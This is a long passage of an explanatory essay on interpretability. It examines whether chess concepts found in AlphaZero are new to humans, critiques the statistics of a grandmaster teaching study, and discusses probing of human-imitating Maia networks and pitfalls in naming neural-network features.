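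The published examples start from the checkpoint after 16,000 training iterations. Students taught with a concept's prototypes improved more than students taught with random positions, both on unseen prototypes and on the random positions.

That last result makes the lessons look less specific to one concept. If the prototypes taught a single concept, random positions should have been better preparation for a test on random positions. Prototypes may just be better teaching material, for example because the right move matters more in them. A stricter control would use the prototypes of a random vector. Schut and colleagues say that a random vector would lead to no improvement, but the control they describe uses random positions.

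After 50 epochs, or passes through a small set of prototypes, the students reached a level on unseen prototypes that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 iterations of self-play. Each iteration used 4,096 positions in the AlphaZero that McGrath and colleagues trained, so at that rate self-play would need between about 41 million and a billion positions. The comparison favours teaching, because the student copies a trained teacher's answers, while a network learning by self-play has to find them itself. It also covers only one concept's prototypes, not general playing strength. But the student can't have succeeded by memorising positions, because it had never seen the ones in the test.

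The filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. That would leave 240 out of 10,000 vectors, and filtering by novelty score would then leave about 175. Schut and colleagues attribute the cut to the 0.2 threshold for choosing a student. This is puzzling, because an untrained network would rarely agree with the teacher, so nearly every candidate should have at least one checkpoint whose agreement is below the threshold. They may also have required students to have a minimum strength, or most candidates may have failed at the teaching step.

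Because so few candidates pass, a small error rate matters a lot. If most candidates were worthless and 1% of those passed by luck, those lucky candidates would make up about 40% of all that passed. Repeating the lessons with fresh prototypes would show how many pass again.

### Late for AlphaZero, early for people

A concept that passes these tests is learnable and useful on new positions, and an earlier AlphaZero didn't play according to it. People may still know it well, because AlphaZero doesn't learn chess in the order that people do. Its last and longest phase of learning includes a lot that people already know. The Decoder's report on McGrath and colleagues' study says AlphaZero spent hundreds of thousands of training steps refining its opening theory, and human players already have many books on openings.

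Ladders in Go are an example of a concept that a network learned late but people already knew. A ladder is a pattern of stones that runs diagonally across the board as one player tries to capture the other's group. The Economist's *The latest AI can work things out without being taught* explains that human novices soon learn to work out how a ladder will end, because the pattern repeats. AlphaGo Zero took longer than expected to master ladders. A version saved before it did so would probably disagree with the finished program about them and might improve with a few examples. The filter could then accept ladders as a late, teachable concept, even though human beginners soon learn them.

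The procedure can also miss new ideas. AlphaZero might learn something early in training that no person has thought of. Two strong versions would then choose the same move, and the search would drop the position before anyone tested it.

### Networks that imitate people

Unlike an early AlphaZero, which has never seen a human game, some networks learn only from human games. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, which uses AlphaZero's type of network but trains on games that people played online. Each version of Maia is trained on players in one rating range to play the moves they would, including their mistakes. Researchers already use Maia in place of people. For example, *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) used the weakest version, trained on players at roughly the 20th percentile on Lichess, to represent less skilled players.

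The newest model in the series, Maia-3, takes the players' ratings as an input. Monroe and colleagues trained it on games played from January 2023 to July 2025 in blitz, a format that gives each player only a few minutes. They sampled the games so that all skill levels were equally represented. Maia-3 predicted 57.1% of the moves people played in a test set of 884,049 positions.

A network like this could provide a more direct test of novelty. A researcher would score each position using a concept vector from a superhuman network, then train probes to predict that score from Maia-3's activations at every layer. Repeating this with known concepts, such as forks, would show how well the probes do when both networks represent an idea.

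Nobody appears to have tested whether the probes can predict the candidate concept from a second superhuman network, trained from a different seed, but not from any network that imitates people. That result would be evidence that the concept is new, because training rewards Maia-3 for representing whatever helps to predict human moves, including any idea that regularly guides people's choices. The novelty score, by contrast, uses human games only as AlphaZero's network represents them.

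Finding the concept in Maia-3 would be weaker evidence that people know it, because Maia-3 also learns to predict who will win, and an advantage that neither player notices can still decide a game. A network may also need to represent a threat to predict when a player will overlook it.

### Weak moves without missing knowledge

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a network, set to a low rating, can be treated as a player who knows little. They used Maia-2, Maia-3's predecessor, which has 11 rating settings, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. They collected more than a million positions where Maia-2 blunders at the lowest setting but finds the best move at higher ones. Then they trained probes for 172 known concepts, such as threats to particular pieces.

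The probes were about 96% accurate on average. For a typical concept, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 11 settings was only 0.57 percentage points. The network still represented the threats when it was set to play like someone who would miss them.

Jiao and colleagues next retrained only the output layer, which turns the final activations into moves, making a separate version for each of 71 concepts. At ratings below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. It still reached 80.0% when the new layer was trained only on activations from the highest setting. On positions that involved other concepts, the retrained layers did worse on average than the original layer in every rating band except the lowest, so they weren't just better at chess overall.

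Maia-2's design partly explains this. *Maia-2* (2024), the paper that introduced the network, describes probes at two points, one just before the layers that use the players' ratings and one after them. For a given position, the activations at the earlier point are the same whatever the ratings are set to, so a low rating can't remove a concept from them. A network trained only on the games of players rated 1100, like the original Maia, would be better for studying what those players know.

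A baseline meant to represent an earlier period has the same weakness. *Matilda* (2026) gets its human-like moves from a Go network that takes a player's rank and a professional year as inputs. With the year set to 2015, before superhuman Go programs, the network could play in the older style and still represent ideas from later games if it also trained on them.

These results also affect how to interpret the AlphaZero filter, where researchers take a difference in moves as evidence that the student doesn't know the concept. A student could agree with the teacher on fewer than 20% of the prototypes and still represent the concept. The lessons would then only change how the student uses that representation. Researchers could check this by retraining only the student's output layer. If that produced the same improvement, the student probably already had the necessary information.

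The analogy with AlphaZero's plans is incomplete because all 172 concepts depend only on the current board. Jiao and colleagues leave multi-move plans to future work.

### What else could hide a concept

A human-imitating network might lack a concept because of the network's design or size. Researchers can control for design by using the same architecture for both the human-imitating network and the stronger one. *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess* (2024) points out that the original Maia shares its architecture with Leela, and Monroe and colleagues used one architecture for both Maia-3 and a new Leela network. But the new Leela network has 191 million parameters and Maia-3 has 79 million, so Leela has more capacity to represent rare concepts. The cleanest comparison would be between two networks of the same size, one trained on human games and the other on engine games.

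The choice of human games is harder to correct for. Blitz players have no time to find ideas that take twenty minutes of thought, and the games don't include what strong players know from books and analysis. The network also gains little in training from learning rare ideas. If an idea decided one move in 10,000, representing it perfectly would raise Maia-3's accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points. Zugzwang could plausibly fail the test because it is rare.

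A weak probe can miss a concept that the network represents nonlinearly, while a strong one can compute the concept from the locations of the pieces even if the network does not. McGrath and colleagues' control, a probe trained on the raw board, would help here too. Researchers could then measure how much each network's activations improve on that control.

Finally, a probe might miss a concept because it was applied to the wrong layer. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) studied a version of Maia-3 with 128 attention heads, the units that move information between squares. Litman switched off each head in turn, at ratings from 700 to 2500, and measured how much the network's score for a particular move changed. Weighting each layer by the size of these changes gives the average depth of the computation. For moves that fork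 the king and queen, this depth increased with every 100-point step in rating, by a total of 0.52 to 0.88 layers depending on the piece. Although the measurements show which heads influence a move rather than where a probe can detect a concept, they are a good reason to probe every layer at several ratings before concluding that a concept is missing.

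## What expert players' scores and comments show

Tests on networks can show that a concept is useful and learnable, but not whether people already know it. To find out, Schut and colleagues gave puzzles to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions in the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players. If players like these already understand an idea, it isn't new to humans, even if it never appears in a game record.

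The published study keeps the players anonymous, but *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post by jk_182 on the chess site Lichess, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik was already familiar with AlphaZero's chess. Doggers reports in *How AlphaZero Learns Chess* that he had co-written McGrath and colleagues' earlier study of the network.

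### Solving, studying and solving again

In the first phase, each grandmaster looked for the best move in a set of positions. In the second, they saw the same positions with AlphaZero's move and the continuation it had calculated. In the third, they were tested on new positions for the same concepts. The puzzles were randomly split between the first and third phases. The players never saw labels for the concepts and weren't told which puzzles belonged together. In each phase, they also wrote down their thoughts in their own words.

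Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. The total of 36 to 48 puzzles per player must include the second phase, which repeats the puzzles from the first, so each player saw about 24 to 32 different positions.

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 0/12 | 4/12 | 3/12 | 6/16 | 13/52 |
| After the lesson | 5/12 | 7/12 | 5/12 | 7/15 | 24/51 |
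| Change in percentage points | +42 | +25 | +17 | +9 | +22 |

The published table lists the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would be correct for a score of 7 out of 16, so either the gain or the reported score is probably wrong. The error has little effect on the total.

Schut and colleagues gave each player a different set of concepts to try as many as possible, because they couldn't know beforehand which ones people would be able to learn. As a result, only one player tested each of the 13 concepts. When a player did badly on a concept, the researchers couldn't compare the result with another player's to see whether the problem was the concept, the puzzles or the player.

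### How much of the gain could be luck

Players' scores improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call this statistically significant. The standard error estimates how much the average would typically vary if someone repeated the study with other concepts and puzzles. A gain about seven times its standard error would be very strong evidence of improvement.

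The average is right, since 11 more correct answers over 13 concepts is 0.85 per concept. But the standard error doesn't fit the other results. The 13 gains are whole numbers that add up to 11, with eight above zero, three at zero and two below. The most even set of gains that meets these conditions is five 2s, three 1s, three 0s and two −1s. Their squared distances from the average add up to about 15.7, which gives

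standard error = √(15.7 / (12 × 13)) ≈ 0.32

Any other set of gains that fits the published counts has a standard error at least this large. The main text doesn't explain where 0.12 comes from, and the human-study sections of the 2023 version by Schut and colleagues give no standard error. One possible explanation, though only a guess, is that the units were mixed up. If 0.12 referred to the share of a concept's four puzzles, it would correspond to 0.48 puzzles, which is compatible with the counts.

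With a standard error of 0.32, a t-test gives p ≈ 0.02, and with 0.48 it gives p ≈ 0.10. A sign test ignores the size of the gains and uses only the probability that 10 coin flips would split 8 to 2 or more unevenly, which is 2 × (1 + 10 + 45)/1,024, or about 11%. The improvement of all four players is no stronger evidence, because four coin flips all land the same way one time in eight.

Pooling the players' answers makes the result look stronger. Correct answers rose from 13 out of 52 to 24 out of 51 (p ≈ 0.02), but this p-value assumes that all 103 answers are independent, when many come from the same player and concept. The pooled result also depends heavily on the first player, who contributed 5 of the 11 extra correct answers after getting 0 out of 12 at first. The other three players together went from 13 out of 40 to 19 out of 39 (p ≈ 0.14).

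The scores for single concepts are noisier still. If the lessons had no effect and every player had a 36% chance of solving any puzzle (the study's overall rate), a concept's score would still change about 71% of the time, with four puzzles before and four after. On average, between four and five of the 13 concepts would improve, as many would get worse, and the rest would stay the same. In the study, eight improved and two got worse, which is better than chance alone would predict on average, but some of the eight improvements are probably luck. Schut and colleagues suggest that humans could learn most of the concepts, but the data can't support a claim about how many.

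The players probably got better at these puzzles, but the evidence is much weaker than a standard error of 0.12 implies. Schut and colleagues call the human study preliminary and a proof of concept.

### Inside the bishop puzzle

One grandmaster seemed to learn the concept behind the puzzle in which AlphaZero provokes a weakness before giving up its queen, improving from 0 out of 4 to 2 out of 4. But if the lessons had no effect, a player would still go from 0 to at least 2 about 8% of the time, so luck alone would produce about one such jump among 13 concepts.

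The grandmaster's direct move to e3 and AlphaZero's detour through g5 lead to the same position, except that the detour leaves a black pawn on h6 instead of h7. After the detour, Black castles, each side captures a knight on d4, and White's queen takes the black pawn left there. Black's remaining knight then moves to g4, uncovering a bishop's attack on the queen. Where most players would look for a safe square for the queen, White takes the knight with a pawn. Black's bishop takes the queen, and White's bishop recaptures. White's pawn capture has also cleared the h-file in front of Black's weakened pawn on h6.

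The detour also has a more ordinary justification. As jk_182 explains, if the bishop goes straight to e3, Black can get a good position by exchanging knights on f3, moving the other knight to h5 and pushing the f-pawn. That push is less effective with the pawn on h6. A player could therefore choose g5 without thinking of the queen sacrifice. Another player could think of provoking the pawn, fail to see that the queen sacrifice works, and move the bishop straight to e3. Only the first player would get the point, though the second might have considered more of the plan.

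It is also unclear how much of the idea the lesson contained, because the line of play printed with this puzzle in the 2023 version doesn't include the queen sacrifice.

### What the grandmasters' comments measure

A grandmaster called the key move in the bishop puzzle "clever". Schut and colleagues also quote players calling the ideas "something new" and "not natural", which sounds like direct evidence of novelty, but neither comment was about that puzzle. "Something new" referred to a black bishop move to b4 in a puzzle for a different concept.

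In the other published puzzle for the same concept, White offers a pawn in front of its own king. According to the published text, the grandmaster described the idea as "useful" but "not natural". In the full comment, these words apply to different moves. The grandmaster called only the pawn move unnatural, and called White's quiet queen move to d2 useful because it keeps a black knight out of e4, protects f4 and puts the queen on a better square in case the pawn later goes to b4.

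A club player would recognise each of these reasons. The grandmaster had missed the plan, but after seeing it could explain the queen move in ordinary chess terms. This is better explained by a known idea used in an unusual place than by an idea that people lack. Most players learn not to push the pawns in front of their king, so a good move that breaks this rule will seem unnatural even if they understand every reason for it.

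The comments "very complicated" and "hard to spot" are about difficulty, while "very nice" and "very interesting" are about taste. A familiar kind of sacrifice can be hard to spot and beautiful, and a new idea can be ugly, so these comments don't show whether an idea is new. Even "something new" is ambiguous. It could mean that the player had never seen the move in this kind of position, or had never come across the reason behind it. Only a new reason would be a new concept. Since the players are anonymous, readers also can't tell whether a comment came from someone who had already studied AlphaZero closely.

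The comments were also free-form notes, from which Schut and colleagues selected a few to publish. They help readers understand individual puzzles, but they don't rate novelty on a scale. They also have no baseline, because nobody asked the same players to comment on equally difficult puzzles from human games.

### Why failing a puzzle doesn't show that a concept is missing

The strongest objection from chess players is about calculation. In jk_182's view, people often know a concept and notice it in the position, but don't play the move because they miss something later in the line. Choosing between several ideas can also be harder than finding them. AlphaZero calculates much better than any grandmaster, so it can choose an idea that a human considered and rejected.

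In the bishop puzzle, for example, whether to provoke the pawn depends on a position five moves later in which White has just lost its queen. Someone who understood the idea perfectly could still misjudge that position.

Players and AlphaZero also have different aims. Schut and colleagues point out that AlphaZero learned to play optimally, while people try to exploit an opponent's limited strength, time or energy. The published scores count agreement with AlphaZero's solution. That is a fair measure when every other move is clearly worse, but when two moves are close, a person may have good reasons to prefer the one AlphaZero didn't choose. Schut and colleagues also list overthinking and differences in puzzle difficulty as factors that may have affected the scores.

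Correct answers in the first phase are also hard to interpret. The grandmasters solved a quarter of the puzzles before any teaching, even though every concept had passed the novelty filter. They may have already known some of the concepts, but a strong player who narrowed each position down to four serious moves and then guessed would also be right a quarter of the time. The players' reasoning for each answer remains private, so outsiders can't tell these explanations apart.

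### Why solving more puzzles doesn't show that a concept was learned

Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have primed the players to look for complex and counterintuitive moves in general, which could improve their scores without teaching them any particular concept. They respond that top players are arguably harder to prime than weaker players because they already look for moves that aren't obvious, but they say the size of the effect is unclear.

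The reply answers only part of the worry. Grandmasters already know that surprising moves exist, but in the first phase they could not know what sort of move solved these puzzles. They could learn this from twelve or sixteen solutions. In the examples Schut and colleagues chose to publish, the answer is often a quiet move where a player would expect an attack or an exchange. A grandmaster who noticed this could use it to choose between two moves that looked equally good, and would need only a few such choices to gain two or three points.

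The test on networks controlled for general improvement by training some students on random positions, but the human study had no such comparison.

The network results give some reason to expect that prototypes might improve a grandmaster's overall play. The student networks that trained on prototypes also improved on random positions. In *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, a doctoral thesis that includes the chess study, Schut (2025) takes this as a sign that they had become better at chess more generally.

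### Is there a concept to learn?

Several players who replied to jk_182's post wondered what the two published puzzles had in common. CheckRaiseMate, a FIDE Master according to *CheckRaiseMate's Blog*, found the research exciting but couldn't identify a common theme. jk_182 answered that the concept is a sort of mixture of easier ones, such as space and recapture, which matches the concept graph.

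CheckRaiseMate had hoped for an idea that players would recognise as sensible as soon as they saw it, and asked whether an idea that nobody can describe is a concept at all or just an arbitrary collection of information in the network. Another reply suggested that the theme might be sacrificing material to gain space around the enemy king, but that doesn't fit the bishop puzzle very well and differs from Schut and colleagues' description.

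They describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to reach strategic and preventive goals, often by improving the placement of White's pieces. This description is so broad that it would fit a large share of good chess plans. They acknowledge that the concepts are highly complex and that their explanations may not capture everything.

A concept can exist even if players can't describe it. Composers built studies around zugzwang long before anyone had a word for it, though they could recognise one when they saw it. Two puzzles are also very few to work from, and jk_182 suggests that people would need more examples. But if strong players can neither say what AlphaZero's puzzles have in common nor tell which ones belong together, their better scores probably come from something other than the concept.

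### Sorting puzzles without labels

This last question is easy to test. A researcher could show players three positions with AlphaZero's continuations, two from one concept and one from another, and ask which is the odd one out. A player who guessed on 30 such sets would get about 10 right on average, and would get 16 or more right only about 2% of the time.

If all the prototypes of one concept came from the same opening, players could sort them by pawn structure without noticing the plan. The two positions that share a concept should therefore look as different as possible, and the odd one out should resemble one of them. The person running the test shouldn't know the answers.

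Leask and colleagues used a similar test for GPT-2, but their wrong options were random features, which made the test easier. For chess, the wrong options should be other AlphaZero concepts that also involve quiet moves and long-term sacrifices.

A good result would show that people can recognise what the vector represents, but not that the concept is new, because players would also do well at sorting forks from pins, which they already know. A bad result would be harder to interpret, because the concept might still be real but too subtle for people to see. Repeating the test after a lesson would help.

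### Separating novelty from difficulty

Researchers could test whether the low scores in the first phase reflect missing knowledge by mixing AlphaZero's prototypes with equally difficult puzzles on themes that players certainly know. They could match difficulty by the length of the solution and how far AlphaZero has to search before it selects the right move. If grandmasters solved 25% of both kinds, the low score would reflect difficulty. If they solved 60% of the familiar puzzles and 25% of the others, difficulty in calculating the moves would be a less likely explanation.

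Expert comments would be more useful if players rated a mixture of ideas from AlphaZero, human games and textbooks without knowing the source of each. They would separately score how familiar each idea is, how hard it was to find and how much they like it. They could also name an earlier game or book with the same idea, which other people could check. If players rated 60% of AlphaZero's ideas as new, but also 50% of the textbook ones, most of the apparent novelty in AlphaZero's ideas would reflect the players' surprise.

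Several people should rate each puzzle, and researchers should report how far they agree beyond what chance would produce. A common measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, suppose two grandmasters each call 80 out of 100 ideas familiar and 20 new, and they give the same answer for 80 ideas. If they answered independently, they would agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Both would call only the same 10 ideas new, and each would call another 10 new that the other found familiar.

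Three chess players scored the features of Lin and colleagues' Leela network for consistency. Those scores measured how clear a pattern was, not whether it was new. An average score also can't show whether the raters agreed about individual features.

### Controls for the lesson

The simplest control for teaching players would copy the one for networks. One group would study a concept's prototypes and another would study random positions from AlphaZero's games. Both groups would see AlphaZero's solutions and then take the same test. If the first group improved by 22 percentage points and the second by 15, only 7 points could come from the choice of prototypes.

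Because few champions are available, it would be more efficient to use them as controls for each other. Suppose one player studies concept A, another studies concept B, and both are tested on A and B before and after the lesson. If each solves two more puzzles on the concept they studied and one more on the other, about half of the improvement on the studied concept is general. Schut and colleagues already gave each player different concepts, so this design would need more puzzles but no more players.

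The test should also include positions where the surprising move is wrong. In a variation of the bishop puzzle, the provoked pawn move might help Black, making it best to move the bishop straight to e3. A player who understands why the detour works should notice the difference, but one who has only learned to expect odd moves will probably go to g5 again. The original scores don't separate these players because they measure only how often someone found AlphaZero's move in positions picked to show the concept.

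This requires more data than four people can provide. Suppose players taught with prototypes solve 47% of the test puzzles, as they did in the study, and players taught with random positions solve 37%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 380 answers from each group. At 12 puzzles per player, that is 32 players per group. They would need more players if answers from the same player tend to be right or wrong together.

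A study could not recruit 64 world champions, and Schut and colleagues note that other players might need to be taught differently. A larger group of ordinary grandmasters could show whether prototypes teach something specific, but their failures would be weaker evidence about what the best players know. Researchers could therefore give the teaching test to the larger group and ask the champions, whose time is limited, to rate how familiar the ideas are.

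## How human categories get read into features

The grandmasters who worked with Schut and colleagues saw puzzles without labels. Researchers or language models name most features much earlier, after looking at a handful of examples. If the name is wrong, researchers can misjudge whether the concept is new to humans.

### The usual way to name a feature

A researcher runs the network on many inputs, collects the ones that activate the feature most, and writes down what they seem to share. A careful researcher then tests this label on other inputs. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) automated this process for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an early language model. A neuron, the simplest kind of feature, is one of the numbers that a layer computes. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron based on pieces of text and the neuron's activations on them.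 It then predicted the neuron's activations on text using only the explanation. Each explanation's score measured how well these predictions matched the real activations.

The analyst's categories can affect how a feature is interpreted at every step, starting with the choice of inputs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) review earlier work and note that explanations of the same neuron change with the dataset. Brain researchers have the same problem. In the Harvard Gazette's *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons 'want'*, Binxu Wang warns that calling a brain cell a "cat neuron" because it responds to a picture of a cat can mislead, since people chose the pictures. Wang and Carlos Ponce instead had a generative AI change the images based on the cells' responses.

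The tool that displays the examples also affects how researchers interpret a neuron. Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) describes a language-model neuron for the *Titanic* that also seemed to have unrelated functions. Often it was detecting that the next word was "boat", but the tool didn't reveal this because it showed only the text before each activation.

When an analyst names a feature after what its examples share, the obvious word may imply a closer match to a human concept than the feature has. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a unit whose activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative, which became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues agree that the label seems reasonable at first glance, but they expect the unit to differ from human ideas of sentiment in systematic ways that the name hides.

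Finally, a label may fit only the strongest examples. Cammarata mentions a neuron for Donald Trump that also responds, more weakly, to MAGA hats and people connected with Trump. A label for the strong activations may still cover most of what a neuron does. When Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of a Qwen language model, its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. But that figure is an average over ordinary text, and a new chess idea might matter in only a few positions.

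### Two opposite mistakes

Suppose nobody has noticed zugzwang, the situation in chess where any move a player makes worsens their position, and a feature responds only when the player to move is in it. Of the 100 positions that activate the feature most strongly, 90 are endings with only kings and pawns, so the analyst labels it "pawn ending". To test the label, the analyst compares positions that activate the feature with random positions that don't. The label correctly classifies 90% of the active positions. If 3% of the random positions are pawn endings, it correctly classifies the other 97%, for an average of 93.5%. The analyst would wrongly conclude that the feature represents pawn endings, a concept every beginner knows.

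The analyst can expose the mistake by instead testing the label only on pawn endings, half of them with a zugzwang. The label then gives a positive prediction for every position and is right 50% of the time, no better than chance.

An analyst can also mistake a new concept for a mixture of familiar ones. A commenter on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagines someone who lacks the concept of entropy, a physical measure of disorder, studying a unit that detects it. The unit activates more when a system gets warmer, and sometimes when two separate gases mix, so the person concludes that it responds to two unrelated things.

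The opposite mistake is to give up after the first label fails. Cammarata found a neuron in a large language model that mostly responded to the letters "pr", but also to some Bengali text and to web addresses in Base64, an encoding that looks like random letters and digits. The decoded addresses contained "pr" words, and translating the Bengali also led back to "pr". The neuron had seemed to respond to an arbitrary mixture because the analyst couldn't read the examples.

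Both kinds of mistake can start from the same observation, that a set of examples has no obvious connection. OpenAI acknowledged this in 2023, writing that neurons with poor explanations might represent many concepts, or a single concept that humans don't understand or have words for.

### The cat and car neuron

The best-known neuron of this sort is 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image network that Google built in 2014. *Zoom In* (2020), which Cammarata co-wrote with Chris Olah and others, described it as responding to both cats and cars. Researchers call neurons with several unrelated meanings polysemantic. The leading explanation was superposition, the theory that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neuron for unrelated concepts because they rarely interfere with each other.

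Introductory articles repeated this reading with varying confidence. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* says there is no shared cause "as far as anyone can tell". Another version of the article, *What are polysemantic neurons?*, says without that qualification that no subtle feature shared by cats and cars activates the neuron. Its evidence is a set of images generated to activate the neuron strongly while differing from each other, which included cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. But the method shows only how varied the images can be, and they could all still contain the same shape.

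In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata argued that people read human categories into features. *I Can See Everything*, thezvi's blog commentary on the essay, quotes Cammarata's account of opening a familiar grid of images and, for the first time, spending a few seconds wondering what *one thing* they might show. The answer was a V shape. Cammarata also reports more than a hundred neurons in the network that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. To find such patterns, Cammarata asks how to describe a neuron without using groups of nouns.

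According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. An October 30 revision to the essay clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

If this is right, a neuron that seemed to represent an arbitrary mixture actually represents something simple enough for a child to draw, and researchers missed it for years because they described the images by the objects in them.

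### Discovery or projection

The V shape might also be a projection. People are good at finding something in common between any two pictures, and many photographs contain a V somewhere, such as a roof, a collar or a road narrowing towards the horizon. The way to find out is to separate the shape from the objects:

| Image | If the neuron detects V shapes | If it is a mixture of cats and cars | If shape and object both matter |
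|---|---|---|---|
| A cat's face or car front with a clear V | active | active | strongly active |
| An open pair of scissors | active | silent | weakly active |
| A curled-up cat or a car from the side, with no V | silent | active | weakly active |
| A snail's shell | silent | silent | silent |

Like the scissors, the pool table and the bullet train are good evidence against the old label, which wouldn't have predicted them. According to a report in the Hindustan Times, the neuron doesn't activate for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, but these examples don't help to choose between the readings, because neither is a cat or a car. The important images are cats and cars without a V. If they still activate the neuron, then "V shape" is only part of the description, which the October 30 revision allows for.

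The person choosing the images shouldn't know how the neuron responds to them, and someone should write down the rival labels beforehand. The Hindustan Times describes the neuron as identifying pointy objects, a slightly different label from "V shape". A narrowing road is V-shaped but isn't a pointed object, so an image of one could help show which label fits better.

Researchers can also examine the neuron's inputs. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) splits a polysemantic neuron into several "virtual" neurons by finding the circuit (part of the network) relevant to each meaning. If cats and cars activate 4e:55 through the same line detectors, the V shape is probably a real unit. If they use separate circuits that meet only at this neuron, the shape is more likely to be something people have added.

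The neuron's output can help as well. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in a Llama language model that raises the probability of the word "John" in response to two unrelated questions, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Someone who studied only the inputs would see a mixture of hacking and scripture. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron could still contribute one concept in one text and an unrelated one in another.

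Agreement among people who say they know a concept when they see it is not enough to validate a label. The new label predicts more than the old one did, so it is a better description, but the evidence so far doesn't show that it is complete.

### From 1.7% to 70%

Cammarata applied the same approach to language models. The Hindustan Times reports that the 2023 project interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, whereas Cammarata now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a newer model, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". About 90% of poles had one main function, 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

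The sample of 500 is large enough, with a 95% margin of error of about 4 percentage points. But the two figures measure different things, and thezvi warns against treating the rise from 1.7% to 90% as a direct comparison. In 2023, GPT-4's short explanations accounted for more than half of the variation in activation for 5,203 of 307,200 neurons, or 1.7%. A neuron can have one main meaning without anyone being able to predict its activation that well.

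"One main meaning" is also a matter of judgement. Cammarata says that the share depends on how many weak activations an analyst includes and on what counts as one thing, such as whether similar idioms in two languages count as one. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks that the definition is too loose and that several of the examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. The Hindustan Times reports that Nanda also thinks researchers may understand some of what a neuron does but find it hard to guarantee that they understand all of it.

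A control with fake neurons would show how often an analyst finds a single meaning that isn't there. A researcher could combine the strongest examples of two randomly chosen neurons, present them as one neuron, and ask the same analyst for its main meaning. Suppose the analyst found one for 40% of the fakes and for every real neuron that had a single meaning. If a share *s* of real neurons have a single meaning, the analyst would report one for *s* + 0.4(1 − *s*) of them. A reported 70% would then correspond to a true share of 50%.

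Cammarata attributes most of the remaining oddities to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to respond to more and more related things during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", later also responded to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", where those two letters never appear together. This explanation needs a similar check, because a long enough chain of associations could connect almost any two ideas. If it is right, the neuron should respond to "diy" before it responds to "do it yourself". Researchers can test this with copies of the network saved during training, and Cammarata reports that the pattern has held up wherever he has looked.

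### Names for features of a random network

A label can be accurate even when the network has learned nothing. Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random parameters and used an automated routine to name the resulting features. In many settings, these features scored about as well as features from trained models.

A language model turns each word into a list of numbers. Even if the layers that follow are random, the word "river" will usually lead to different activations from the word "tax", so a dictionary can contain a feature for "river", and the label "river" will predict that feature well. The concept comes from the text rather than the network. One proposed explanation of the results is that the data already contain many overlapping concepts, which a random network largely preserves.

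A high score shows that a label fits a feature, but not that the network learned the concept. Trained networks clearly contain features that come from learning, but the average score doesn't show whether a particular dictionary contains them.

The same would probably happen in chess. AlphaZero's blocks add their output to their input, so even an untrained version would pass along the locations of the pieces. A dictionary built from that version could contain a feature that the label "black knight on f6" describes perfectly.

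Random networks could also produce features that nobody can name. Their layers combine piece positions arbitrarily, so a feature might respond to a white pawn on b3 together with a black rook anywhere but h8. An analyst who didn't know the feature came from a random network might mistake it for a concept new to humans. Researchers looking for new concepts should therefore run the whole search on an untrained network too. If analysts couldn't name 30% of the features in trained AlphaZero, but also couldn't name 25% in the untrained version, the unnamed features would be poor evidence of superhuman knowledge. The factors that McGrath and colleagues couldn't explain need the same comparison.

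### How far a description reaches

Tigges and colleagues used three tests to find out whether their descriptions of neurons were specific. In the detection test, another language model read a description and judged whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. In the simulation test, a model used the description to predict the neuron's activation word by word. The researchers then switched the neuron off and replaced its strong activations with the predicted ones, which repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. In the third test, a model used the descriptions to write new text, some of which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

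The 95% is weaker evidence than it seems, because the label "pawn ending" would separate zugzwang from random positions almost as well. A label that is too broad has a harder time passing simulation, where it is used to predict how strongly the neuron fires. Writing new text to fit the description shows that the description covers something that activates the neuron, but not that it covers everything that does.

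*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* uses harder comparisons. It scores explanations of why one chess move is better than another. An explanation consists of motifs, short programs that return True or False for a position, such as "White has a passed pawn". Stockfish generates three groups of positions:

- *Positives* follow the best move and keep its advantage.
- *Negatives* follow a weaker move.
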